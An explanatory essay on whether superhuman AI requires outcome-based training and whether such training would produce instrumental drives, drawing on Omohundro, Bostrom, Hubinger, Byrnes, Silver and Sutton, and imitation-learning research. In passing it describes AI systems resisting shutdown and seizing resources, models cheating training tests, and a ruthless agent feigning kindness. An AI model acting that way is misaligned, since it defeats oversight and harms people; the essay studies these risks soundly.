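# Does superhuman AI require outcome-based training, and would that bring back instrumental drives?

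## What does it mean to say that superhuman ability needs outcome-based training?

Instrumental drives are tendencies to acquire resources, avoid shutdown or gain influence because these things help with almost any goal. Early writers on AI risk expected them in every sufficiently intelligent machine. Many later writers expect them mainly from outcome-based training, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a good result. If they are right, people might largely avoid these drives by building AI that outperforms humans without training it on outcomes. The necessity claim is that nobody can build it that way. Its meaning depends heavily on what counts as "superhuman" and "outcome-based".

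### From intelligence to training

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the classical thesis its early form. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would show certain drives unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. The example in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk from March 2008, is a chess robot. A robot that somebody has switched off plays no more chess, so a robot that picks its actions for their effect on its chess has a reason to prevent the switching off. It also has a reason to take space, time, matter and energy, since more of these helps with chess as with nearly everything else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then supplied the usual name, instrumental convergence. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, held that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for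 a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources, and he repeated the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He tied it to intelligence directly: the more intelligent the agent, the likelier it is to recognise these reasons. (He disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return is a convergent aim for most adults, and nobody has a drive to do it.)

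Both arguments start from an agent that already has a goal. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it runs on neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. Language models later made this look more like an assumption than a definition, because they could write working code and explain tax law without any obvious aim of their own.

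Many writers explain these models' competence as the result of copying. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, describes how training turns the observation that the next letter is "a" into the behaviour of producing "a" in that context. The model has no motive for copying, unlike a teenager who takes up skateboarding out of, say, admiration for someone who does it. The pseudonymous essay *Where do you get your capabilities from?* (tailcalled, 2023) describes the general case, in which a system becomes competent either by searching for actions with good consequences, which the essay calls consequentialism, or by mimicking people who are already competent. Mimicry brings a good part of human values along with the skill, because the copied behaviour already serves those values.

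The training-source view holds that instrumental drives come from outcome-based training and not from intelligence as such. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argues that training on pure prediction should yield a predictor and not an agent, and that this has held up through a lot of scaling. In early 2024, Hubinger had given a 5–10% chance that scaled-up prediction alone would cause a catastrophic problem, and a 20–25% chance that outcome-based training on long tasks that influence the world would. By late 2025 he had cut the estimate for prediction to 1–5% and still worried most about outcome-based training on such tasks. These are one researcher's judgements, and he says developers had not yet done much of the training he fears, so the claim that it produces instrumental drives was mostly untested when he wrote.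 He also gave a 10–15% chance to a possibility that fits the view less neatly, in which further training brings out a misaligned character that the model had already learned from text.

Cohen and Hutter go further than Hubinger. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an AI that did so would be a terrible imitation of a human. Others still defend the classical thesis. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI systems to drivers with different destinations who nearly all have to stop for fuel. Like the chess robot example, this comparison assumes that the system already has a goal. Attempts to formalize the thesis mathematically are also disputed, and Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to the leading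 theorems.

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, grants that imitators are not ruthless by default but says that imitation will never reach artificial superintelligence. The claim that outcome-based training is necessary is much stronger than the claim that it is the quickest or cheapest route. Instrumental drives could return even if only the weaker claim is true, provided developers take that route.

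### How developers make a current model

Developers first pretrain a neural network on an enormous body of mostly human text. They adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Given a question, it may answer or may produce more questions, because people also write lists of questions. Pretraining is by far the largest example of imitation learning, which is training a model to reproduce the outputs of demonstrators.

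Supervised fine-tuning applies the same calculation to a smaller, more carefully selected set of sample conversations, in which a person, or often another model, gives the kind of answer the developer wants. When the samples come from another model, the technique is called distillation, which means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs or output probabilities.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes several answers to a prompt, people rate them, and the developer shifts the model towards the kind they preferred. Usually a second model learns to predict the ratings and supplies most of the scores. As tailcalled points out, raters mark down a harmful suggestion after reading it and thinking about what would happen, without trying it out. Developers can also have a model judge answers against written principles, as Anthropic did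 with its Constitutional AI method. Byrnes adds that developers design this stage to keep the weights close to their pretrained values, sometimes with an explicit penalty for drifting.

Reinforcement learning on checked answers (RLVR) does not use a rater. The model attempts a maths problem or a coding task many times, a program checks the final answer or runs the tests, and training strengthens the attempts that passed. This verifiable-answer reward does not require anyone to approve of the reasoning or even read it. Byrnes notes that models exploited bugs in some early training environments to pass by cheating.

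Byrnes illustrates how much each training stage contributes with "somewhat-made-up" probabilities that a network will produce a hard proof when prompted for one: 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF, and 30% after RLVR. Pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the probability rises, or about 95% (he says 99%). But the later stages take the model from almost never finding the proof to often finding it. Byrnes also warns that the pattern may not hold if RLVR is scaled up enough.

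Reinforcement learning in environments extends outcome-based training to tasks with many steps. The model uses tools such as a terminal or a browser, sees the result of each action before taking the next, and earns a reward based on the final state. When tests in a sealed software sandbox determine the reward, this is still close to checking an answer. An open-world reward is different because it depends on something like a sale, a user's reaction or a finished project. Hubinger's example is Vending-Bench, an evaluation in which a model has to run a business and make money over a long period. Vending-Bench is a test, not a training task, but he argues that training on tasks like it would directly favour acquiring resources, staying in operation and gaining influence. In late 2025, he thought developers were clearly moving towards this kind of training.

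Real training runs are messier than this sequence. Developers mix stages, repeat them, and use one model's outputs to start the next.

### How far each training signal depends on results

A training stage can be more or less outcome-based. The table runs from signals that don't directly take an output's consequences into account to signals based almost entirely on them.

| Training signal | What raises the score | How results come in | Typical use |
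|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | Matching the next token a person wrote | Only through the writers, who had learned what works | Pretraining, some supervised fine-tuning |
| A teacher's outputs | Matching another model | Through whatever trained the teacher | Distillation |
| Human approval | A good rating for the answer | The rater imagines them | RLHF |
| Judged steps | A judge's acceptance of each step | The judge asks whether the step is sound, whatever the final answer | Process supervision |
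| Checked answers | A program's confirmation of the final answer | Directly, but they stay inside the test | RLVR |
| Effects in the world | Something that happens after the model acts | Directly, and they involve other people, money and machines | Training with open-world rewards |

Even pretraining, in the top row, depends indirectly on outcomes. tailcalled argues that consequentialism is the root of all capability, since the people whose text the model copies had to find out somehow what works. But pretraining does not link the model's own behaviour to its results.

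In the middle of the table, judged steps sit below approval because the soundness of a step is closer to a fact about the task than a reader's approval is, but one could reasonably swap them. A method's place also depends on the details of its set-up. In one form of human feedback, the system acts in reality or in a simulation and the human only chooses the target, which tailcalled rightly treats as ordinary consequentialism. Likewise, a developer who builds a step judge from records of which steps led to correct answers is indirectly training on outcomes.

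Rejection fine-tuning is hard to classify as either imitation or outcome-based training. The model makes, say, a hundred attempts at each problem, a program discards the failures, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rest with the same next-token objective as pretraining. The update rule is that of imitation, with the model learning to imitate its own successful attempts. But the program selects those attempts by result, so it keeps code that passes the tests through a trick as well as code that solves the problem properly. The first small update even moves the weights in the same direction as the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, with a reward of one for a pass and zero for a fail.

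By the definition of outcome-based training, then, rejection fine-tuning belongs in the row for checked answers. How much selection it adds depends on how often the model already passes. If the model passes half the time, keeping only the passes adds one bit of selection per example. If it passes once in a thousand attempts, this adds about ten bits, and further rounds add more. A model that surpassed its teachers by "imitating" its own best attempts would therefore not be a counterexample to the claim that superhuman ability needs outcome-based training, because the attempts it imitated were selected by their results.

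### Three meanings of "superhuman"

A model can be better than any one of its demonstrators. A model trained on the games of a thousand club chess players might beat every one of them and still lose badly to a grandmaster. A model can also surpass its sources in breadth. One with a fair command of Portuguese, contract law and organic chemistry knows more subjects than nearly anyone whose text it learned from. Even people sympathetic to the necessity claim concede this. tailcalled, for example, expects imitation to reach roughly the level of top humans across all domains "and a bit beyond that", because it learns from all the best people at once.

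Being better than the best human at a task is harder, since nobody has written down examples at that level for the model to copy. Chess programs reached that level long ago, but only in chess. Wikipedia's article on superintelligence quotes Bostrom's broader definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", and the chess program Fritz falls well short of that. Whether imitation could produce superhuman performance probably depends on the task, and in particular on whether the best humans are limited by slips that a model could average away or by needing ideas that nobody has had. The question matters less for safety when the task is narrow. Byrnes, who is about as pessimistic as anyone in this debate, says he is happy to have ruthless optimisers playing chess and designing chips, whereas Omohundro presented his chess robot as alarming.

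When Byrnes says imitation cannot get to superintelligence, he has in mind open-ended discovery, which means building new fields of knowledge on top of one another for a long time without human input. In a thought experiment from the discussion beneath his post, millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box with a virtual world. The question is whether they would produce a new civilisation's worth of science. Something in the box has to decide which new ideas to keep, and the argument is that errors pile up unless those decisions depend on the ideas' consequences.

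A commenter objects that humans in the box would manage it, so a model that failed would be a poor imitation of humans, and its failure would not show a limit of imitation itself. The reply is that a model can learn to imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory, but not the process that took him from one to the other, at least not well enough to apply it to a subject missing from the training data. This is an empirical prediction about how far imitation generalises, and neither side offers an experiment that would settle it.

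The claim that superhuman ability needs outcome-based training could be false if "superhuman" means better than the model's demonstrators, true for some tasks and false for others if it means better than the best human, and true if it means capable of open-ended discovery. A model that outplays the people it learned from refutes the claim only for the weakest of these senses, and has no bearing on the sealed box.

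## How does the argument run from superhuman ability back to drives?

The argument that superhuman AI will bring instrumental drives back has four premises, and people who accept some of them often reject others.

1. Imitation is bounded by its demonstrators. This is false if a system trained only to imitate people can outperform them.
2. Going beyond the demonstrators therefore takes selection by results, which means trying things and keeping what works. The tests here are whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or brings out ones already there, whether distillation or judging the steps could do the job instead, and which superhuman abilities could arise without outcome-based training.
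3. Selection by results produces instrumental drives. This depends on why rewarding outcomes would have that effect, and on whether checkable answers and real-world results produce different behaviour. It also matters whether a superhuman imitator would be free of drives to begin with.
4. Somebody will build such systems. The open question is whether developers will use outcome-based training even where something else would do.

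Premises 1 and 2 make up the necessity claim. Premise 3 is the worrying half of the training-source view, so anyone who is reassured by language models being imitators has more or less accepted it already. Premise 4 makes the argument a forecast rather than a conditional claim.

The argument works only if its terms mean the same thing in every premise, and their meanings can easily shift. For example, "results" can mean that a program confirms a proof or that a company turns a profit. If training on confirmed proofs is enough for superhuman mathematics, and only training to pursue profit produces drives, then superhuman mathematics doesn't bring the drives back.

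### Competence needs an explanation

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, gives a particularly detailed version of the argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. He starts by saying that nobody has to explain why a clod of dirt never founds a company, but that there has to be an explanation if an AI founds, staffs and grows innovative companies for years, or invents new scientific paradigms, because random actions would almost never produce those results.

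Byrnes claims that only two explanations of skilful behaviour work in practice. One is consequentialism, in which the system has something that amounts to desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Reinforcement learning agents and planning algorithms work this way. The other is imitation of skilled humans. *Foom & Doom 2* applies this distinction to an AI that outputs "blah", where "blah" turns out to be part of a skilful plan. A current language model outputs "blah" mainly because people would write it in similar circumstances. The kind of AI Byrnes expects later would output "blah" because it belongs to a plan the AI wants to carry out, and the AI would want this because of its past and present rewards.

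Byrnes takes the question from tailcalled's *Where do you get your capabilities from?*, which goes through the known sources of ability one at a time. Programmers can write solutions by hand, but there are far too many useful subtasks for that. A system can learn to predict recordings of the world, which teaches it what the world is like but mostly not how to act. That leaves copying and consequentialism, and tailcalled regards consequentialism as the root of all the others. One argument for this uses the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. On this view, ability depends on how well a method fits a particular environment, so information about that environment has to come from somewhere.

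This is weaker than premise 2. Information can get in through observation as well as through trial and error. A system that had learned orbital mechanics from telescope records might work out a trajectory nobody has flown. Working it out would be a search by consequences, but the search would run on a learned model, and nobody would have had to reward the system for a successful flight. So a system can use consequentialism when it plans without having had outcome-based training. (For Byrnes this is no comfort, since he counts planning algorithms among the dangerous ones.)

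tailcalled's use of "consequentialism" is also extremely wide. It covers evolution, markets and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in pretraining as well as in later stages. If pretraining counts, then all ability does come from consequentialism, but nothing follows about drives, because base models are the standard example of competence without them. The essay itself treats imitation as a special case. It says that the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any amount of intelligence can serve any goal, applies to consequentialist optimisers and breaks down for imitators.

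Commenters asked Byrnes how he knows there are only two explanations. He concedes that conventional programming can do impressive things too, but doubts that it leads to superintelligence. If another approach looked plausible, he says, lots of people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is decent evidence about the approaches people know today, but much weaker evidence about approaches nobody has thought of. One commenter suggested an ordinary process as a third explanation: people constantly update on things that surprise them, which doesn't look like copying anyone and doesn't seem consequentialist enough to be very risky.

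### Two routes to the same place

Based on these two explanations, Byrnes expects superintelligence to be ruthless by default, whether or not language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation. If they do, Byrnes argues, they will never get far beyond what humans have written, and developers will reach superintelligence through a different kind of AI that draws on consequentialism. If somebody does take language models far beyond human data, the only way to do it is to give them the full power of consequentialism.

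He thinks the first is more likely. He has in mind "brain-like AGI", a type of reinforcement learning agent that nobody has invented yet. It would learn a model of the world, use that model to plan, and learn from reward which plans are worth carrying out.

Byrnes's main evidence that something can go far beyond its training data is human history. People have had the same brain design since the Pleistocene, yet they invented language, science and industry from scratch, with no outside source of training data. Byrnes attributes this to reinforcement learning and planning in the brain. He bases premise 4 on his view that AI able to do the same would have a quadrillion-dollar market.

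The either/or concerns where development ends up and is much less informative about the path there. A language model could receive a good deal of outcome-based training, go somewhat beyond human data, and still get most of its character from human text. One commenter expects optimists to bet on this, a consequentialist with human-like goals because imitation came first. Byrnes doesn't say at what level of ability imitation stops being enough. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he said that he used to predict a "plateau" for language models but had dropped the word, since chess engines keep getting better at chess. He now expects language models to keep improving in some respects, never match the human brain in others, and have more trouble the further they go beyond what humans have done. He also admitted that he would probably have guessed too low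 if pressed earlier to predict how much they can do.

### Learning Go without people

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program by the AI company DeepMind, is the best-known example of selection by results going past human ability. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had started by learning from thousands of games by human amateurs and professionals. AlphaGo Zero skipped this step and began with completely random play against itself (DeepMind, 2017). It quickly passed human level, then won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version that had defeated a human champion. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes its successor, AlphaZero, which applied a similar method to chess and shogi as well as Go.

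The 100–0 score doesn't measure how far imitation can go, because the losing program was not a pure imitator. Human games were only the first stage of its training. The match shows that selection by results is sufficient for superhuman Go, even without human examples. Premise 2 requires such selection to be *necessary*, and for abilities much broader than Go. Go also has exact rules and an undisputed winner, and a program can easily play millions of games. These conditions hold in very little of science or business.

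Go does not support premise 3. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from wins and losses, and it can only place stones. If selection by results produces instrumental drives, it must do so only in settings where resources and influence are available and useful.

David Silver and Richard Sutton think the approach can work beyond board games. Silver led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, and Sutton is a Turing Award winner whom The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes as the head of DeepMind's Alberta lab. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept premises 1 and 2 in nearly the same form as Byrnes, and they are enthusiastic about the result. They write that imitating humans "has not and likely cannot" produce superhuman intelligence across many important topics. New theorems and technologies are by definition not in existing human data, and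 in their view the data that could still improve a strong system was running out. An AI trained on the best human reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits. People needed experiments to get past such ideas, and Silver and Sutton expect an AI without contact with the world to become an echo chamber for whatever people currently believe.

They argue that relying on human approval imposes a similar limit. If an expert rates a recipe before anyone bakes it, the system can't learn that the recipe is better than the expert thinks. They propose a "grounded" reward instead, which is based on what happens afterwards. A person can still provide this reward, for example by eating the cake and reporting that it was tasty.

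Silver and Sutton's main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. This is better evidence for premise 2 than Go is, because human proofs exist in large numbers and the program gained a lot by going beyond them. But a proof checker provides a reward about as precise as the one the rules of Go provide. Silver and Sutton admit that earlier reinforcement learning never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones, and they forecast that it now will.

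Their agreement with Byrnes suggests that premises 1 and 2 aren't just a product of pessimism. But they aren't neutral, since both men have spent their careers on reinforcement learning. According to *Learning from experience* (2026), Silver has since left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, with a reported seed round of about $1 billion. This gives premise 4 at least one example of someone trying.

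### Inside the sealed box

Byrnes imagines language models sealed in a box with thousands of years to build new sciences on their own, and asks what would replace human data in the long run. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues by elimination.

One place to store the new knowledge is the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. The models could fill it with textbooks they had written themselves. Byrnes thinks they would handle so much interlocking material badly if nothing like it were in their weights. His example is a model trained before linear algebra existed. He is confident that it would fail if somebody put matrices, rank, determinants, eigenvectors and the rest into its context and then asked tricky questions.

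A commenter wondered whether clever people who forgot everything after an hour could still invent things by taking obsessive notes. Byrnes answered by imagining a series of adults from before linear algebra existed, each given an hour and the notes of everyone before them. He says none of them would ever advance the subject, because it takes longer than an hour to get a feel for the concepts. This is plausible for people, but it is less clear whether it applies to a model that reads a textbook in seconds. Researchers could test part of this question by keeping one subject out of a model's training data.

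If the context window isn't enough, the weights have to change as the models learn, and the updates need training data. If the models train on whatever seems right to them, they will train on some mistakes, become more confident in them, and build on them in the next round of thinking. After a billion rounds of this, Byrnes says, the models get dumber. So the box needs some ground truth for deciding which ideas to keep, and he thinks this basically amounts to an objective function, a rule for scoring results. Over the subjective centuries, the updates it selects come to make up nearly all of the training data, so the influence of human text fades, along with the niceness that came with it.

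The point about accumulating errors is strong. Some outside check seems necessary over such a long time, and a model that trains on the ideas that passed the check is getting outcome-based training. The argument that this training leads to ruthlessness is weaker. In a box devoted to mathematics, a proof checker could reject every invalid proof. It couldn't identify which theorems were interesting, so it isn't a complete solution, but it would select ideas for being correct rather than for what they gain the model in the world. Byrnes thinks that anyone who worked out the details would find that the box either needs ruthless agency from the start or creates it while running, but he doesn't work them out there himself. On this evidence, the box supports premise 2 for open-ended discovery, but premise 3 needs other support.

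### Imitating the learner

An obvious way around the argument is to imitate how people learn as well as what they have learned. Byrnes says in the comments that he and Cole Wyeth argued about this at length in 2025 without resolving it. Wyeth proposes an agent trained solely through imitation, with better algorithms that stay faithful to a human over much longer periods. People learn, so a faithful imitation would also learn, and in the way people do. Wyeth expects the obstacles to be very similar to those developers already face in getting language models to learn continually.

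Byrnes replied with a challenge from chess. In it, AlphaZero trains through self-play to an Elo rating of 2500, roughly grandmaster level, and then stops. A second network gets the complete record of how AlphaZero improved from zero to 2500, and has to continue the improvement to 3500 by extrapolation, with no further self-play and no changes to its weights. A player rated 1,000 Elo points below an opponent scores about one point in 300 games. Byrnes is sure the second network would fail, and he thinks a person who comes to understand a new field over months is doing the same kind of thing AlphaZero did as it improved through self-play.

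Wyeth agreed that imitation learning would fail the challenge as stated. But he thinks a future imitation learner could meet it if it had the same chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero. Byrnes doubts even that, and considers the problem a deep deficiency of imitation.

Wyeth concedes quite a lot with this condition. A learner that plays millions of games finds out who won them, and the learning process it copies uses those wins to decide what to keep. The agent would be trained to imitate, but it would improve by learning from results. Wyeth would still keep the safety argument, because the agent would be copying human learning, including human scruples.

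Byrnes worries that developers would get continual learning from somewhere else. He imagines a Pac-Man player that learned from people who were all very nice to the ghosts. If a developer then lets it keep improving with the score as its reward, it will soon stop being nice to the ghosts. Wyeth answered that he doesn't want to add a second objective of this kind. It is unknown whether anyone can build the long-range imitator he wants instead.

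### Must a consequentialist be ruthless?

Several commenters pointed out that humans are consequentialist enough to have built a civilisation and are mostly not ruthless. Byrnes agrees, but says that evolution gave people social instincts through an unusual reward function, and that nobody yet knows how to write one like it for an AI. He thinks a solution "probably exists" and is working on finding one. He says only "probably" because producing a kind human may also require a human body and a childhood in a human community, at human speed. Premise 3 is therefore a claim about what happens by default, given what researchers know now, and it would stop being true if his research succeeded.

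One commenter is more hopeful about existing methods, and thinks there is an over 50% chance that training a model to have a good character, and continuing that training during later learning, would produce nice AIs. Byrnes doubts that the character would survive unlimited open-ended learning, because the objective behind the new knowledge would dilute it. The commenter replies that developers could keep adding character training so that its share never shrinks to nothing, and that a model might interpret new experience in light of the values it already has, as people often do. The dilution argument works only if the new data pushes against the old character, which even a million correct theorems might not do.

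Another commenter suggested selecting for kindness directly, with equally capable AIs as judges. The commenter argued that pretending to care about one's friends while exploiting them takes effort and usually fails, so the honest strategy might win. Byrnes thinks the effort is emotional, not intellectual, since people easily switch between thinking about a television show's plot and thinking about its actors. A ruthless agent could also copy a kind agent's behavior whenever doing so benefits it. He therefore expects such training to favor kind agents no more than ruthless ones, assuming the judges can't read the AI's thoughts.

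Silver and Sutton would let the reward change over time. A network would combine signals such as heart rate or exam results into a reward that suits the user's goal, and the user's satisfaction would be used to correct it. If a system started to make too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it had used up the Earth's resources. They admit that this guarantees nothing, and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods. Byrnes also distrusts signals like satisfaction. He argues that a powerful optimiser turns "it's good if the human is happy" into maximising the probability that the human is happy, which it could do by forcibly drugging the human.

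Asked what might change his mind, Byrnes named two results that would at least confuse him. He would "definitely" be confused if a company trained a network from random weights, with no pretraining, on checked answers alone and got a general AI that wasn't psychopathic. He would probably be confused if a model had so much training on checked answers that its written reasoning was no longer recognisable as any language, and it still behaved well. AlphaGo Zero was trained in the first way, but it can only play Go, so its behaviour can't show whether it is psychopathic.

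## Can a system trained only to imitate people outperform them?

The argument's first premise, that imitators can't outperform their demonstrators, is false as a general claim, and simple arithmetic is enough to show this. Work on imitation learning often assumes something like the premise. A survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), notes that researchers usually aren't trying to surpass the expert and value imitation more for handling cases the expert never covered. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says conventional methods are critically limited because they assume good demonstrators when real ones are fallible, and it adds reinforcement learning to overcome this.

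### Averages and votes

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers a setting in which k experts label the training data. For an input such as a chess position, each expert has some probability of choosing each possible output. One expert, chosen uniformly at random, supplies the output for each input. The learner has unlimited data, can fit any function, and is trained only to fit that data. A reward function measures how good the outputs are, but the learner has no access to it. "Transcendence" means that the learner's average reward is higher than the best expert's.

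Under these conditions, a perfect imitator reproduces the average of the experts' probabilities. If half the experts always move the bishop and half always move the knight, it moves each of them half the time. Its average reward is then the average of theirs:

R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k ≤ the largest of R₁, …, Rₖ

This is the paper's Proposition 1, which formalizes the usual intuition about imitation. A bigger network or more data wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes unlimited network size and data.

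But people who generate text with a language model don't have to use the probabilities it learned unchanged. They usually set a "temperature". At temperature 1, the model draws each output with the probability it learned. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the outputs that were already likely, and close to zero the model nearly always gives its most likely output. Under Proposition 2, the model beats the best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always choosing the most likely output beats the best expert. Zhang and colleagues describe choosing the most likely output as a majority vote among the experts, although the winning output needs only more support than any other, not more than half.

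Suppose a model is trained to imitate many equally good chess players, without any information about which moves are good, and a player's score is the share of positions in which they find the best move. In 80% of positions, each player finds it 60% of the time. In the other 20%, each finds it 30% of the time and otherwise makes the same tempting mistake as everyone else. Each player then scores 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%, and so does the model if it plays each move as often as they do. If it instead always plays the players' most common move, it is right every time in the first group of positions and wrong every time in the second, so it scores 80%, which is 26 points higher than any player it learned from.

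Shared mistakes limit how much voting can improve on imitation. In the second group, lowering the temperature reduced the chance of the right move from 30% to zero, and adding more players of the same kind would leave the score at 80%. If shared mistakes covered 60% of positions, voting would pick the right move 40% of the time, compared with 42% for faithful imitation.

Each player in the example could score 80% without help by always playing the move they choose most often in that position. The model outperforms them by playing like one of them without the mistakes. Proposition 3 covers the clearest case, a single expert who plays perfectly except for an occasional random move.

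Voting achieves more when people make different mistakes. Suppose two chess players each find the right move in a position 40% of the time. Otherwise, one always plays a move that loses a rook, and the other always plays a move that loses a queen. Each player's most frequent move is wrong, so removing slips by always choosing that move would make both of them worse. Averaged across the two players, the right move is played 40% of the time and each blunder 30%, so a vote would always select the right move.

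### Weak players, stronger model

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained several networks on games from the online chess site Lichess, whose records for January to October 2023 contain about a billion games. Each network had 50 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in a written list of moves. They were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings, but the records included each game's result.

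Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three strength settings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 500 points below an opponent scores about one point in twenty games, so the model capped at 1000 was far better than anyone it had learned from. It still wasn't good at chess. Its rating was close to the provisional 1500 that Lichess gives new players, and slightly below the weakest Stockfish setting in the test, which was rated about 1550.

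The gain came mainly from a small share of positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning to compare the 1000-capped model's moves at low temperature with those it would have sampled at temperature 1. The average chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points, from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions it rose by more than five. This is consistent with a weak player playing sensibly until one bad blunder. The model still chose the engine's favourite move only about 30% of the time, up from 23%.

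The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its players, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in its data. They measured how widely players' moves were spread in positions that appeared over 100 times in a sample of a million games. The spread was largest in the data capped at 1000 and smallest in the data capped at 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player with noise added, but that a 1500-rated player isn't a noisy 2000-rated player, because the 1500-rated player's remaining errors come from gaps in understanding that others at that level share.

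I would be wary of leaning on this explanation too heavily.

Three models are weak evidence for this, and the measure covers mostly openings and endgames, because nearly every position in the middle of a game is unique. A small network that isn't given the board position might also plateau near 1500 whatever games it is trained on. Chess networks trained on an engine's evaluations don't test the same thing, because they learn from a demonstrator that is already superhuman. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is no evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert.

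### Knowing who to copy

Proposition 1 assumes that every expert is equally likely to label every input, but on the internet, lawyers write much more about law than cryptographers do. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 10% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of law and cryptography questions, each scores 50%. If each writes 95% of the text in their own field, a faithful imitator scores 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 10% = 86% in both fields, even at temperature 1.

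Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection. They distinguish it from skill denoising, which is the voting effect, and skill generalisation, in which a model combines pieces of knowledge that no single expert has all of. For two experts, they prove that selection can beat both only if, on average, the expert more likely to write about a question also answers it better. This assumption is reasonable for contract law but less so for diets or vaccines, where people with the least knowledge may write a great deal.

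They tested all three effects on a large network of facts that had the structure of real Wikidata data but invented names, so that no model could know the answers in advance. Simulated experts wrote simple sentences about the facts, and some of the sentences were wrong. They then trained a language model on the sentences and had it complete each fact.

In the denoising test, every expert had the same chance of knowing any given fact and gave random wrong answers for the facts it didn't know. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model completed over 80% correctly when it always chose its most likely answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts', as Proposition 1 predicts. But the experts' errors were independent by design, which is about the best case for voting.

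To study selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert knowledge concentrated in some of them. Even when each expert knew only 1% of all the facts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. This result is the most relevant to current language models, whose breadth comes from writers who each know very little of the whole.

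Generalisation was much harder. The test questions combined two facts from different experts. For example, "the capital of the country where Ana was born" combines a fact about Ana with a fact about a country. The model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, had learned the separate facts almost perfectly. It had also trained on 80,000 examples that combined facts from a single expert's knowledge. It answered 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing based on which names often appear together. More varied wording raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it above 60%, because the model could then recall one fact at a time, which turns the problem back into selection.

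So a model can give correct answers that none of its sources could have given. But anyone who had read both experts could have given them, and this model failed to give many of them even though it had memorized both halves. Abreu and colleagues also say their framework doesn't capture "skill discovery", meaning it doesn't explain how a model might acquire an ability that isn't a cleaned-up, well-chosen or combined version of its sources' abilities.

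### Predicting a person can be harder than being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that human ability isn't a ceiling for a different reason. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, asks the reader to imagine a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The page's author only had to multiply. A system that predicts the page from left to right sees the product first, so to predict the next number reliably it has to factor the product, which is far harder. (He doesn't expect a language model to manage this for large primes.)

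Less exotic text has the same property. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which its authors may have been unable to predict. People also spend days polishing a passage that a model has to predict one token at a time. And predicting exactly which mistake a person will make takes more understanding than making it. Yudkowsky concludes that next-token prediction keeps rewarding greater ability long after a model passes the human level. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, uses the same point to reject the idea that these models can't surpass the smartest human authors.

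Experimental results are the most important example here because they are measurements of the world that people only wrote down. A model that learned to predict them would be learning about nature, and could in principle find regularities that no author had noticed. It is therefore slightly misleading to call this part of pretraining "imitating human text".

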